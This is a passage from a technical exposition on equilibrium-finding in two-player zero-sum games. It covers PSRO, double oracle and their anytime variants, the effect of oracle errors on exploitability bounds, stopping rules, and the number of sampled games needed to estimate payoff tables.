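Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, use the same relation. Putting the regret bounds into it gives

exploitability ≤ √(k_row ln k_row / 2T) + √(k_col ln k_col / 2T) + ε̄_row + ε̄_col.

With 20 policies per player and 10,000 rounds, each square root is about 0.055, so exploitability is at most about 0.11 plus the two average oracle errors. The correction for rounds that trigger new windows adds less than 0.004.

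Suppose both oracles have an error of 0.40 for the first 2,000 rounds and 0.05 afterwards, and the populations stay at 20 policies:

| Rounds | Average oracle error of each player | Square-root terms, both players | Bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.11 |

The early errors fade in proportion to 1/T, while the later error of 0.05 per player remains however long the run continues.

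### The cost of new policies

The basic version of online double oracle calls the oracle in every round, which could mean 10,000 training runs per player. If it calls the oracle only once every m rounds, up to m rounds before each new window lack the guarantee in step 2. The correction then rises to at most m(k − 1)/T, provided the run ends with a call that adds no new policy. In the example with 20 policies and 10,000 rounds, calling the oracle every 10 rounds would add at most 0.019 per player.

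When responses are trained, the algorithm also needs a rule to stop every new network from starting a new window. Dinh and colleagues describe a version that adds a response only if it would have reduced the total loss in the current window by more than a threshold. With a threshold of √t after t rounds of a window, the bound increases by √(k/T) per player. In the same example, this raises 0.11 to about 0.20 before adding the oracle errors.

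We also can't tell from the theorem how large k will be. In experiments with random payoff matrices, Dinh and colleagues found that as the number of strategies grew, k levelled off at a value that depended on how many strategies the equilibrium mixed. In 15 larger test games, equilibria used few strategies, such as 23 out of 1,470 in their version of Connect Four. But in the bigger-number game, k has to reach n if both players start at 0, even though there is an equilibrium with a single strategy per player. The best response to any mixture of numbers up to M is at most M + 1, so averaging doesn't let the players skip numbers.

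Part of the dependence on k comes from resetting the weights. *Virtual Double Oracle* avoids this by giving each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start. One payoff evaluation is enough to calculate that weight, because a policy's total loss over τ rounds equals τ times its loss against the opponent's average mixture. If the two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one has weight 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each a probability of 1/3.

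Each new policy raises the bound by an amount that depends on its share of play. If each player starts with one policy, adds 19 more and gives each new one half the play when it is added, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.05 with the best learning rate, compared with 0.11 above. But the bound covers only switches to policies the players have already discovered, not the rest of the full game, so it includes no oracle error. The theorems also assume exact payoffs, and the only evidence they come with for trained responses is experimental.

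### Fictitious play needs errors that vanish

In fictitious play, each new response becomes part of the average to which the other player responds next. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, analyse a version with approximate responses. For row, the update is

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − aₙ₊₁)xₙ + aₙ₊₁(rₙ + mₙ₊₁),

where rₙ is an εₙ-best response to column's current mixture, aₙ₊₁ is the step size, and mₙ₊₁ is random noise. Column updates in the same way. Ordinary fictitious play has no noise, exact responses and step sizes of 1/n.

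Leslie and Collins prove that the mixtures converge to the set of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games under three conditions:

- The step sizes shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite.
- The noise averages out as the run continues.
- The response errors εₙ shrink to zero.

Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the weight of any early mistake in the average shrinks toward zero. With step sizes of 1/n, the first 100 responses make up 1% of the average after 10,000 rounds. With step sizes of 1/√n, which also satisfy the conditions, they make up less than 10⁻⁷⁷ of it.

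The errors may vanish at any rate. An earlier result by Van der Genugten (2000) allowed only particular sequences of errors and step sizes of 1/n. Swenson, Kar and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms*, also require no minimum rate at which errors vanish, and prove similar results for a broader class of methods, including some in which players receive delayed information or move at different times.

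Because the theorem lets the oracle improve arbitrarily slowly, it doesn't bound how good the mixtures are after a given number of rounds. For example, an error of 1/ln n satisfies the condition but is still 0.11 after 10,000 rounds and takes about 485 million rounds to fall to 0.05. If the oracle keeps missing some better responses, its error may not shrink to zero, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Unlike the bound for online double oracle, the theorem gives no limit on exploitability for a fixed ε.

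Even with exact best responses, the known general convergence rate for fictitious play is very slow. Dinh and colleagues list it as roughly T^(−1/(n+m−2)), where T is the number of rounds and n and m are the players' numbers of pure strategies. With 20 strategies per player, halving this bound would take 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, times as many rounds. Whether fictitious play always converges in polynomial time is a long-standing open question, known as Karlin's conjecture.

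### Checking an average after the run

The guarantees for averaging methods depend on past errors because they are calculated from the history of the run. After the run, we can instead train new responses to x̄ and ȳ and apply the two-sided bound to those mixtures.

In the 10,000-round run above, the errors over the whole history gave a bound of 0.35. If the new responses have measured gains of 0.03 and 0.04 and errors of at most 0.05 each, exploitability is at most 0.17. This bound doesn't depend on the early errors of 0.40, but it still requires an upper limit on the errors of the two new responses.

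## Setting training budgets and deciding when to stop

PSRO's guarantee depends on why the loop stops. If neither player's last response gains more than δ, neither player can gain more than δ + ε by deviating. Stopping for other common reasons gives a weaker guarantee or none, and a run that stops early can return a worse strategy than it started with. Training length matters most at the end of a run, because only the responses to the final mixtures enter the bound.

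### What each stopping rule proves

| The loop stops when | Limit on each player's true gain |
|---|---|
| both oracles return policies already in the populations | ε |
| both measured gains are at most δ | δ + ε |
| the restricted value changes by less than a threshold | none |
| a fixed number of rounds or episodes runs out | last measured gain + ε, if the last responses were trained against the mixtures the run returns |

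As we saw earlier, the second rule replaces the first when the oracle trains neural networks.

The third rule can end a run too early, even with exact oracles. Its advantage is that the restricted value can be computed directly from the existing payoff table. In a symmetric game, that value is 0 whenever both players have the same population. In the three-strategy game, it is 0 in rounds 1 and 2, so the rule ends the run at its first opportunity, just after exploitability has risen from 2 to 4. In games without symmetry, the value can also stay constant because row's new policy raises it and column's new policy lowers it by the same amount.

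A fixed training budget is often unavoidable. It does no harm if the last responses were trained against the mixtures the run returns, but often they weren't. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) gives the standard PSRO loop, in which each round adds the new responses and recomputes the mixtures, and the run ends by returning the recomputed mixtures. As the last section explained, the bound doesn't cover these new mixtures, and they can be more exploitable than the old ones.

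### Why stopping early can leave a worse strategy

A new best response does well against the opponent's current mixture, and nobody has yet trained a policy to beat it. The restricted equilibrium therefore tends to put a lot of probability on the newest policies, whose weaknesses don't yet appear in the payoff table.

In *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) found that the restricted equilibria from the first rounds of PSRO strongly favoured the latest responses. They examined only one run each on Liar's Dice, a small version of Battleship and a four-throw version of rock-paper-scissors, but we would expect this pattern from the way the PSRO loop works.

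In the nine-strategy game that McAleer and colleagues built in 2022, exploitability rises in every round but the last. Each strategy beats only the one just before it, by a margin that grows along the sequence, and all other pairs draw. Playing the newest strategy is always a restricted equilibrium, because nothing in the opponent's population beats it. Until the last round, however, the next strategy in the sequence does beat it, by a larger margin each time.

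To get simple numbers, we can extend the three-strategy game with margins that double, so that strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and so on up to a margin of 128. The published game uses a different formula for its margins. If the solver always picks the newest strategy, exploitability starts at 2 and doubles each round, reaching 256 in round 8 before it falls to 0. A user who ran out of time after eight rounds would do much better to return the first strategy than the newest.

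### Anytime double oracle

An anytime algorithm is one that we can stop at any point without ending up worse off than before. McAleer and colleagues turned double oracle into such an algorithm, anytime double oracle, by replacing the single restricted game with one for each player. In its own restricted game, a player may use only its population, but the opponent may use any strategy of the full game. Each round has four steps:

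1. Choose row's mixture x over its population to make min u(x, j) as large as possible, where j ranges over all of column's strategies. Call the result L.
2. Choose column's mixture y over its population to make max u(i, y) as small as possible, where i ranges over all of row's strategies. Call the result U.
3. Find a best response to x for column and a best response to y for row. If several are equally good, choose one that isn't in the population yet.
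4. Stop if neither player has a new best response. Otherwise add the new ones and repeat.

L is the highest payoff that row can guarantee with its population, and U is the lowest payoff that column can hold row to with its own. The exploitability of the pair (x, y) is therefore U − L.

Exploitability never rises because policies never leave a population. Every mixture available to row in one round is still available in the next, and the best guarantee over a larger set of mixtures can't be lower, so L never falls. By the same argument, U never rises, so U − L never rises either.

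In the second round of the three-strategy game, row's population contains strategies 1 and 2. If row plays strategy 1 with probability p, it earns 1 − p against column 1, −p against column 2 and −2(1 − p) against column 3. The lowest of these payoffs is highest at p = 2/3, where row earns −2/3 against both column 2 and column 3. So L is −2/3 and, by symmetry, U is 2/3. Exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3, whereas double oracle raises it to 4.

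The example also shows why step 3 requires a new response. Against this mixture, column's strategies 2 and 3 are equally good. If the oracle returned strategy 2, which column already has, the population would not change and the run would be stuck at an exploitability of 4/3. McAleer and colleagues call this a drawback of the method compared with double oracle, and suspect it could be a problem for trained responses. They suggest rewarding the oracle for diversity, although this bonus adds to the oracle error, as we saw earlier.

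Since each round before the last adds a new strategy, the algorithm must stop in a finite game. To see that it stops at an equilibrium, let y′ be the unrestricted opponent's equilibrium strategy in row's restricted game, and let x′ be the corresponding strategy in column's. Then L = u(x, y′) and U = u(x′, y). Both x′ and y′ mix best responses, and at the end the populations already contain all best responses. Row could therefore have chosen x′ in its restricted game, and column could have chosen y′ in its own. Since they did at least as well with x and y,

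L = u(x, y′) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x′, y) = U.

L can never exceed the value of the game and U can never be below it, so both equal the value and exploitability is 0.

For the nine-strategy game with doubling margins, the two algorithms compare as follows:

| Round | Double oracle | Anytime double oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.65 |
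| 6 | 64 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms need all nine strategies to reach equilibrium. The anytime version makes it safe to stop early, but it doesn't guarantee a short run or a large drop in exploitability in a given round.

### Solving the restricted games approximately

Steps 1 and 2 require listing all of the opponent's strategies, which is impossible in a large game. McAleer and colleagues' second algorithm, RM-BR DO, avoids this. It starts row with equal probabilities over its population, finds the opponent's best response, shifts row's probabilities towards the policies that do well against that response, and repeats. The shifts follow a no-regret rule like the one in online double oracle, so the shortfall in row's guarantee is at most its total regret divided by the number of updates.

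With 20 policies, payoffs between 0 and 1, and the weight-updating rule from the last section, the regret bound requires about 600 exact best responses to solve one player's restricted game to within 0.05. An exact oracle can compute that many in a small game, but 600 per player in every round is impractical if each response takes hours of training.

Let ε_solve be the largest amount by which either player's mixture falls short of the best guarantee its population allows. In round t, write L_t for row's best possible guarantee and ℓ_t for the guarantee of the mixture it actually uses. For any earlier round s,

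ℓ_s ≤ L_s ≤ L_t ≤ ℓ_t + ε_solve.

The first inequality holds because no mixture beats the best one, the second because the population has only grown, and the third by the definition of ε_solve. Row's guarantee is therefore never more than ε_solve below its guarantee in any earlier round. The same is true for column, and adding the two gives

exploitability in round t ≤ exploitability in round s + 2ε_solve.

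McAleer and colleagues state this result only for consecutive rounds, which alone would allow exploitability to rise by 2ε_solve every round. Their inequality supports the stronger version because it compares both rounds with the best possible guarantees, which never get worse. If ε_solve is 0.02, exploitability after 100 rounds is at most 0.04 above its lowest earlier value, whereas the consecutive-round version would allow a total rise of 4.

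In the papers, ε is the error in solving each restricted game, not the oracle error. The regret argument that bounds ε requires an exact best response at every update.

RM-BR DO stops when U and L are within a chosen tolerance of each other. With exact responses, their difference is the exploitability of the current pair, so stopping guarantees that the exploitability is within the tolerance. With trained responses, the rule checks only the measured gains and doesn't account for either oracle's error.

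### Anytime PSRO

Anytime PSRO, or APSRO, makes the method affordable by training a single opponent policy throughout the round instead of computing a new best response for every update. To choose row's mixture, it does the following:

1. Start with equal probabilities over row's population and a fresh policy for column.
2. Train column's policy for a small number of steps against row's current mixture.
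3. Shift row's mixture towards the policies that do well against column's policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then add column's policy to its population.

A second process does the same with the roles reversed. The method uses as many training episodes as PSRO. More training steps between shifts bring the column player's policy closer to a best response, but the same budget then allows fewer shifts.

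The guarantee is lost because column's policy may be far from a best response at any stage. Suppose its training never finds strategy 3 in the three-strategy game. In the second round, row then prepares only for strategies 1 and 2, and its safest choice against those is always to play strategy 2. If row's training also misses strategy 3, exploitability is 4, as in ordinary PSRO. McAleer and colleagues say that APSRO lacks the guarantees of the exact methods, and their case for it is experimental.

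They compared it with PSRO using deep reinforcement learning in three games. In the continuous game, the players choose points on a two-dimensional landscape.

| Game | Training per response | Measure of exploitability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100,000 episodes | exact | similar to PSRO, with a much smoother curve |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | 1.5 million time steps | trained responses | lower than PSRO, with a slightly smoother curve |
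| Continuous hill-climbing | 100,000 episodes | trained responses | lower than PSRO throughout, with few increases |

The last game shows how much stopping early can hurt PSRO. PSRO's measured exploitability rose manyfold and took about 5 million episodes, enough to train 50 responses, to fall back to the level of a random starting policy.

The exploitability figures for the second and third games come from training new responses from scratch with the same settings as in the runs. They are lower bounds, and the new responses could miss the same weaknesses that the runs missed. The Leduc result doesn't have this problem, but it is the least favourable to APSRO. A separate Leduc experiment used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every situation, as the oracle and trained it for 500,000 episodes per round. APSRO did better than PSRO there, but both finished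 with much higher exploitability than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard poker algorithm that works through the game tree.

In some of the 2024 experiments, ε_solve seems to have been too large. APSRO's exploitability varied more than PSRO's in a tiny Battleship game, and McAleer and colleagues suspect that the rounds were too short for the mixtures to settle. They had tuned the budget of about 800,000 episodes and 20,000 mixture updates per round on Leduc, then used it for every tabular game. The tabular experiments also scored the last mixture in each round, whereas the regret bound applies to the average of the round's mixtures. The deep-learning experiments scored the average.

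### Keeping the best round so far

A simpler remedy is to run ordinary PSRO and return the mixtures from the round with the lowest exploitability. This performed slightly worse than APSRO in the 2024 paper. By construction, the exploitability of the returned mixtures can't rise with more rounds, but the method requires measuring exploitability in each round.

With trained responses, a user has to use the sum of the measured gains in place of exploitability, and that sum may be lowest in the round where the oracle did worst. If both oracles miss strategy 3 in the three-strategy game, the measured gains add up to 2 in the first round and 0 in the second. The rule then keeps the second round, whose exploitability is 4. To avoid this, a user should save the mixtures from several rounds and compare them using new, better-trained responses.

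### Self-Play PSRO

APSRO still adds one response per player in each round, and in most implementations that response is deterministic. This is slow when an equilibrium mixes many pure strategies, such as all 50 in an enlarged version of rock-paper-scissors. Adding a single policy that plays all 50 with equal probability would reach that equilibrium immediately.

Self-Play PSRO, the main contribution of the 2024 paper, tries to add a policy of this kind. In each round, row trains an extra policy against column's response while that response is still training against a mixture that includes the extra policy. Because each keeps adjusting to the other, the extra policy goes through many different behaviours. At the end of the round, the algorithm adds the extra policy's average over the round to row's population, along with row's usual response to column. The extra policy learns from the same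 games, so the run needs no more episodes, but it needs more computation and stores twice as many policies.

Each response was trained for 300,000 time steps in four-throw rock-paper-scissors and 750,000 in Liar's Dice and small Battleship. With these budgets, the method reached lower exploitability than APSRO and PSRO, especially in early rounds. After five rounds of the rock-paper-scissors game, the final mixture put far more probability on the averaged policies than on the ordinary responses, which suggests that these extra policies caused the improvement. A variant that used ordinary restricted equilibria instead of anytime mixtures did worse, and its exploitability sometimes rose sharply in two of the three games.

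McAleer and colleagues report that Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than APSRO, and that its exploitability can rise slightly, because the mixture has to adapt to a policy that is still changing. They suggest switching to APSRO after some rounds but give no principled rule for when to switch. They also don't prove that the averaged policy is close to an equilibrium. Adding a policy to the population can't raise the lowest exploitability that a mixture of its policies can achieve, but it can make that mixture harder to find.

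### A threshold that rises with time

The stopping threshold δ decides when the loop ends. Online double oracle can use a second threshold, τ, to decide which responses enter the population. In the version mentioned in the last section, Dinh and colleagues add a response after t rounds of a window only if it would have saved the player a total of at least

τ = √t.

The required total grows, but the required average gain per round is √t/t = 1/√t, which shrinks:

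| Rounds in the window | Total gain required | Average gain required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Early in a window, only a large improvement justifies adding a new policy and a fresh set of weights. If the population stays the same for a long time, policies that offer smaller improvements become worth adding.

The earlier term of √(k/T) per player comes from improvements that the player rejects. These add at most √Lᵢ to the player's regret in a window of Lᵢ rounds, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total over k windows is at most √(kT). With 20 strategies per player and 10,000 rounds, this raises the bound on exploitability by about 0.09.

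Other schedules also work if the sum of the thresholds at the ends of the windows, divided by T, tends to zero. A threshold of 0.05t doesn't work, because it lets each player turn down an average gain of almost 0.05 forever.

Dinh and colleagues present the threshold as a way to compute best responses less often, because each one can take hours or days. But their pseudocode computes a best response in every round and then decides whether to add it, so the threshold limits the size of the population without reducing the number of training runs. To save training, a user also has to call the oracle less often, which loosens the bound, as the last section showed. When the oracle is inexact, rejecting a response shows only that this response gained too little, so the bound must still include the average oracle error. The paper's experiments didn't use the threshold.

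### Where the episodes go

Published training budgets for Leduc poker range from 10,000 to about 800,000 episodes per response. None of the papers that report these budgets derives them from a target for ε. In 2022, for example, McAleer and colleagues chose their deep-learning settings by how quickly and how well a response learned to beat a fixed opponent.

Short training runs look cheap, but they can lead to larger populations, and the payoff table grows with the square of the population. Suppose each pair of policies plays 3,000 games, as in McAleer and colleagues' Leduc experiments:

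| Policies per player | Episodes per response | Training episodes | Payoff-table episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 10 million | 7.5 million |
| 100 | 50,000 | 10 million | 30 million |

Halving each policy's training and doubling the number of policies leaves the total amount of training unchanged but quadruples the computation needed to fill the payoff table. Comparisons that count only training episodes, as theirs do, leave out this increase.

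Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) remove the payoff table in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*. Like APSRO, their method trains a response while adjusting the opponent's mixture against it, so it doesn't need the payoffs between stored policies. It also trains several responses in parallel and starts each new mixture from the previous one. On Leduc and Kuhn poker (a three-card game), they report exploitability similar to that of existing PSRO methods, with less than a tenth of the samples and less than a fiftieth of the running time.

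The chosen budgets explain most of the saving in samples from removing the payoff table. Training 100 policies for 10,000 episodes each takes 1 million episodes, and filling a 100-by-100 table with 1,000 games per entry takes 10 million, so removing the table cuts the total from 11 million to 1 million. With 100,000 training episodes per policy, removing it would only halve the total.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if each restricted game is solved exactly, its value moves steadily in the restricted player's favour, which is the anytime property again. They also prove a regret bound for the mixtures, but their convergence rate also requires the trained response to have low regret over all policies in the full game, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. The evidence for the savings comes from measurements in two small games.

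PSRO trains each player's response on a separate set of games. Joint experience best response, a method by Bighashdel and colleagues, instead trains both responses on one set of games played with the current mixtures. In Leduc, with 100 rounds and 10,000 episodes per response, this reduces training from 2 million episodes to 1 million.

The difficulty is that the shared games show only what the current mixtures do, whereas a best response may depend on moves that they rarely or never make. In Kuhn poker, where the mixtures covered every situation, the method stayed close to PSRO. In Leduc, it stagnated at a higher exploitability. Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies:

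- **Caution.** The response copies the current mixture wherever there is little data. This helped only moderately, even though the experimenters picked the best cut-off for "little data" in every round, which a real user couldn't do.
- **Exploration.** While collecting data, each player departs from its mixture with probability q at each decision. Random moves worked best at q = 0.1 and did harm above 0.4. Using the response under development for these moves worked better, with the best result near q = 0.5, and came close to PSRO.
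- **Occasional separate training.** Every tenth round used separate games for each response. Together with the second kind of exploration, this matched PSRO for about 1.1 million training episodes.

Their theorem covers the exploring version. If each response is within ε of the best against the exploring opponent, the final pair is an (ε + 2Rq)-equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. At q = 0.1, the exploration term is 0.2R. At q = 0.5, the most successful setting, it is R. No player can gain more than R by deviating, so the bound is trivial there.

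The published proof sketch also doesn't fully match the method. It relies on payoffs being linear in a mixture over whole policies, which fits an opponent that decides once per game whether to explore, but the method lets the opponent explore at every decision. With ten decisions and q = 0.1, the opponent departs from its mixture at least once in 65% of games, so a policy's payoff may change by as much as 0.65R. The theorem also assumes a known ε, and Bighashdel and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of games may not contain enough information to find an ε-best response.

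Global PSRO, from Zhang and colleagues, puts more effort into each addition so that it needs a smaller population. It trains candidates against several mixtures and picks one by its effect on population exploitability, as described earlier. It then adds that candidate along with the response it trained to estimate the effect. Mixtures that are far apart are more likely to produce different candidates, because a small enough change in a mixture doesn't change its best response if that response is unique.

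With K candidates, each round needs K responses and K estimates, all of which require more training. Zhang and colleagues keep the training manageable by sharing one network among the candidates. They report lower exploitability than earlier PSRO methods for the same number of game interactions. They also prove that the method reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds if the candidates always include the response to the ordinary restricted equilibrium and the method chooses that response in a tie. This result assumes exact best responses, so no proof covers the saving in training or the accuracy with trained responses.

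### Loose training first, tight training before a claim

Early responses only need to be useful additions, because their oracle errors don't enter the final bound. A response that gains more than δ after a short training run has shown that the current mixtures aren't good enough, and more training wouldn't change that conclusion. A response that gains less than δ after a short run tells us very little. The training budget should therefore depend on what the oracle has found:

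1. In early rounds, train each response briefly and add it if it gains more than δ. If the run might end without warning, use anytime mixtures.
2. When neither player finds a gain above δ, increase the budget, for example tenfold, and start from new random weights. If the longer search finds a gain, add the response and continue the loop.
3. When the largest affordable budget finds no gain above δ for either player, freeze the mixtures. Adding the last responses and solving again would create new mixtures that nobody has tested.
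4. Train the final responses separately for each player against the frozen mixtures, using the original payoffs and no diversity bonus, and without exploration by the opponent. Report their gains and the training budget.

The last step may take more training than the loop. For two players, fifty rounds with 10,000 episodes per response take 1 million episodes. Ten final responses per player with 100,000 episodes each take another 2 million. If any final response gains more than δ, the run isn't finished, and that response should go into the population.

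## Estimating payoffs from play and adding up the total error

PSRO estimates each entry in its payoff table by averaging a finite number of games, so it solves a slightly wrong restricted game. If every entry is within α of the true payoff, an equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2α-equilibrium of the true restricted game. A user can compute the final bound on exploitability without the table, using two payoffs measured with new games and an upper limit on each oracle error.

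### From estimated payoffs to true ones

Let û(i, j) be the average score when row's policy i plays column's policy j, and suppose it differs from u(i, j) by at most α for every pair in the populations. A mixture's payoff is a weighted average of entries, so its error is also at most α. Let (x, y) be an equilibrium of the estimated table. Then for every policy i in row's population,

u(i, y) ≤ û(i, y) + α ≤ û(x, y) + α ≤ u(x, y) + 2α.

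The middle inequality holds because (x, y) is an equilibrium of the estimated table, and each of the other two adds α to the error bound. The same argument works for the column player. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any number of players.

One player can lose the full 2α. Suppose column has a single policy, and row's two policies have true payoffs of 0.50 and 0.66 against it. If each estimate can be off by α = 0.08, both estimates could be 0.58. The solver may then choose the weaker policy, and row earns 0.16, or 2α, less than it would with the better one.

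In a zero-sum game, if ŵ = û(x, y), no policy in row's population has a true payoff above ŵ + α against y, and no policy in column's population holds x's true payoff below ŵ − α. The two players' gains from switching within their populations therefore add up to at most 2α, the difference between these bounds, rather than 4α.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that every equilibrium of the true game is a 2α-equilibrium of the estimated game, and that every 2α-equilibrium of the estimated game is a 4α-equilibrium of the true one. They also note that small payoff errors can create or remove exact equilibria, so the estimated mixture may be very different from the true one. For example, if two policies always draw, any mixture of them is an equilibrium, but an error of 0.01 in favour of one policy makes always playing that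 policy the only equilibrium of the estimated game.

Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) show in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* that the payoff a strategy guarantees and the best guarantee available each change by at most α. The restricted game's value is therefore accurate to within α even if the mixture isn't.

These results cover only policies in the table. If the loop stops because both gains calculated from the table are at most δ, each player's true gain in the full game is at most

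δ + 2α + ε.

The 2α appears because a gain is the difference between two estimated payoffs, each of which can be off by α. With α = 0.08, sampling error alone could hide a gain of 0.16 or produce one that doesn't exist, so a threshold of δ = 0.02 is hard to justify.

### How many games a table needs

Hoeffding's inequality, which we used earlier for sampled transitions, gives a value for α. Suppose payoffs lie in a range of width c, the table has N entries, and each entry is the average of m independent games. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − p, every entry is within

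α = c√(ln(2N/p) / 2m)

of its true value. The N inside the logarithm comes from a union bound, which adds up the chances that each entry is wrong.

With payoffs between −1 and 1, 20 policies per player and 3,000 games per entry, we have c = 2, N = 400 and m = 3,000. At 95% confidence, p is 0.05, so ln(2N/p) is about 9.68 and α is about 0.08. For a single entry chosen in advance, the error would be about 0.05.

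| Error on all 400 entries | Games per entry | Games for the table |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.08 | 3,000 | 1.2 million |
| ±0.05 | 7,700 | 3.1 million |
| ±0.02 | 48,400 | 19 million |
| ±0.01 | 194,000 | 77 million |

A larger population raises the error only slightly but requires many more games in total. With 100 policies per player and 3,000 games per entry, α rises only from 0.080 to 0.093, but filling the table takes 30 million games.

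The union bound doesn't require the errors in different entries to be independent, so a user can deal the same sequence of shuffled decks to every pair of policies. Both policies in a pair must still be fixed before their games begin. If N is the size of the largest table the run could produce and the loop never replaces old entries, the same 95% guarantee covers every round.

Tuyls and colleagues applied a similar bound to a payoff table from a PSRO run on Leduc poker. Each player had three policies, each pair of policies had played 100 games, and payoffs could range from −13 to 13. Estimating every entry to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would have required about 886,000 games per pair. (This figure includes a factor of 2 inside the logarithm that the printed formula omits.) With 100 games per pair, the formula above gives an error of about ±4.7 at 95% confidence, while the estimated payoffs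 ranged only from −6.1 to 1.1.

They also examined three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, whose pairings had 63, 65 and 133 recorded games. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, they had at least 78% confidence that every estimate was within 0.15 of the true payoff. The version that looked strongest was therefore a 0.3-equilibrium strategy among the three, which is a weak guarantee when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

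### Reducing the number of games

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs, so it overstates the error when most games end with similar scores. Cousins and colleagues give a sample count that also uses the variance v:

1 + 2 ln(3N/p) × (5c/2α + v/α²).

If the payoffs in the Leduc example had a standard deviation of 3, v would be 9. N is 18 because that version penalises illegal moves and each player's payoffs need separate estimates. With these values, the count would fall from 886,000 to about 68,000. The formula doesn't help in an evenly matched win-or-lose game, where v is about 1 and c is 2. For the 400-entry table and α = 0.08, it requires about 4,400 games per entry, compared with 3,000 under Hoeffding's bound.

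We can also stop sampling some entries early. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues propose a method that starts with 100 samples, doubles the number in each stage, and drops strategies that it can already rule out of any equilibrium. For mixed equilibria, it rules out a strategy only if another beats it by a clear margin against everything the opponents might still play. In their tests on finding pure equilibria, the method gave smaller errors than uniform sampling for the same number of samples in games with 324 or 1,024 payoffs. Uniform sampling was slightly better in games with 8 or 24 payoffs.

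This kind of pruning is risky in PSRO because the table keeps growing, and a policy that looks useless against the current opponents may be the best response to one added later. The later algorithm by Cousins and colleagues avoids this problem because it keeps every policy and stops sampling an entry only once its estimate is accurate enough. Entries with little variance therefore finish early.

These guarantees are usually conservative. When Areyan Viqueira and colleagues cut the calculated error to 62.5% of its value, their results on randomly generated games still met the guaranteed success rate.

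### The final check needs two payoffs

Once the run has ended, we no longer need every entry to be accurate. When we add the two measured gains, the payoff of the current mixtures cancels, as it does in exploitability:

g_row + g_col = u(r, y) − u(x, c).

To estimate u(r, y), we play row's final response r against column's final mixture y, drawing a new policy from y at the start of each game. To estimate u(x, c), we do the same with row's mixture x and column's response c. The payoff of x against y isn't needed.

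The two-sided bound holds for any pair of mixtures, so this calculation needs no separate term for the error in the table. Large errors in the table may make the mixtures more exploitable, but they can't invalidate the check. Calculating the two payoffs from the table instead would allow an error of up to 0.08 in each, and so up to 0.16 in their difference, even after 1.2 million games.

The final check must use new games, because choosing the checkpoint (saved version of the policy) with the highest score biases that score upward. Suppose row's training produces 20 checkpoints that all truly earn 0 against y, and each plays 3,000 win-or-lose games. The standard error of each average is about 0.018, and the highest of 20 such averages is typically about 1.87 standard errors above the truth, so the best checkpoint appears to earn about 0.034.

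Choosing among final mixtures leads to the opposite and more dangerous mistake. Suppose 20 saved pairs of mixtures all have a true value of 0.05 for u(r, y) − u(x, c), and we measure each payoff with 3,000 games. If we choose the pair with the lowest measured value, that value will typically be about 0.002, so the pair will look almost unexploitable.

Using the same games to choose policies and estimate their payoffs creates what Areyan Viqueira and colleagues call the multiple comparisons problem. One solution is to choose the policies with one set of games and measure them with a fresh set. Another is to include every candidate in the union bound. With 20 checkpoints per player and 100,000 games per checkpoint, this raises the error per payoff only from about 0.009 to 0.012, but the check takes 4 million games instead of 200,000.

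Training scores can't replace new games either, because the policy was still changing while it earned them.

### A full error sum

Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and we fix x, y, r and c before playing 100,000 new games to estimate each of the two payoffs. Row's response r earns an average of 0.03 against y, and x earns an average of −0.02 against column's response c. The measured total is 0.03 − (−0.02) = 0.05.

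With two payoffs and 95% confidence, the error in each is at most

2√(ln(80) / 200,000) ≈ 0.0094,

so the error in their difference is at most about 0.019. We also assume, for illustration, that neither oracle error exceeds 0.1.

| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measured total | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Sampling error | −0.019 | +0.019 |
| Oracle errors, assumed to be at most 0.1 each | 0 | +0.200 |
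| **Exploitability** | **0.031** | **0.269** |

As before, the lower limit holds however weak the oracles are. The upper limit is 0.069 plus both oracle errors. If we don't know a limit on those errors, we can only say that exploitability is at most 2, the width of the payoff range.

The 95% confidence refers only to sampling error. It doesn't make the assumed 0.1 any more likely to be true.

Playing a million games per payoff would reduce the total sampling error from 0.019 to 0.006, but it would lower the upper limit only from 0.269 to 0.256, because almost all of that limit comes from the assumed oracle errors and the measured total. Once sampling error is this small, training stronger final responses is more useful than playing more games, because stronger responses may reveal a larger gain.

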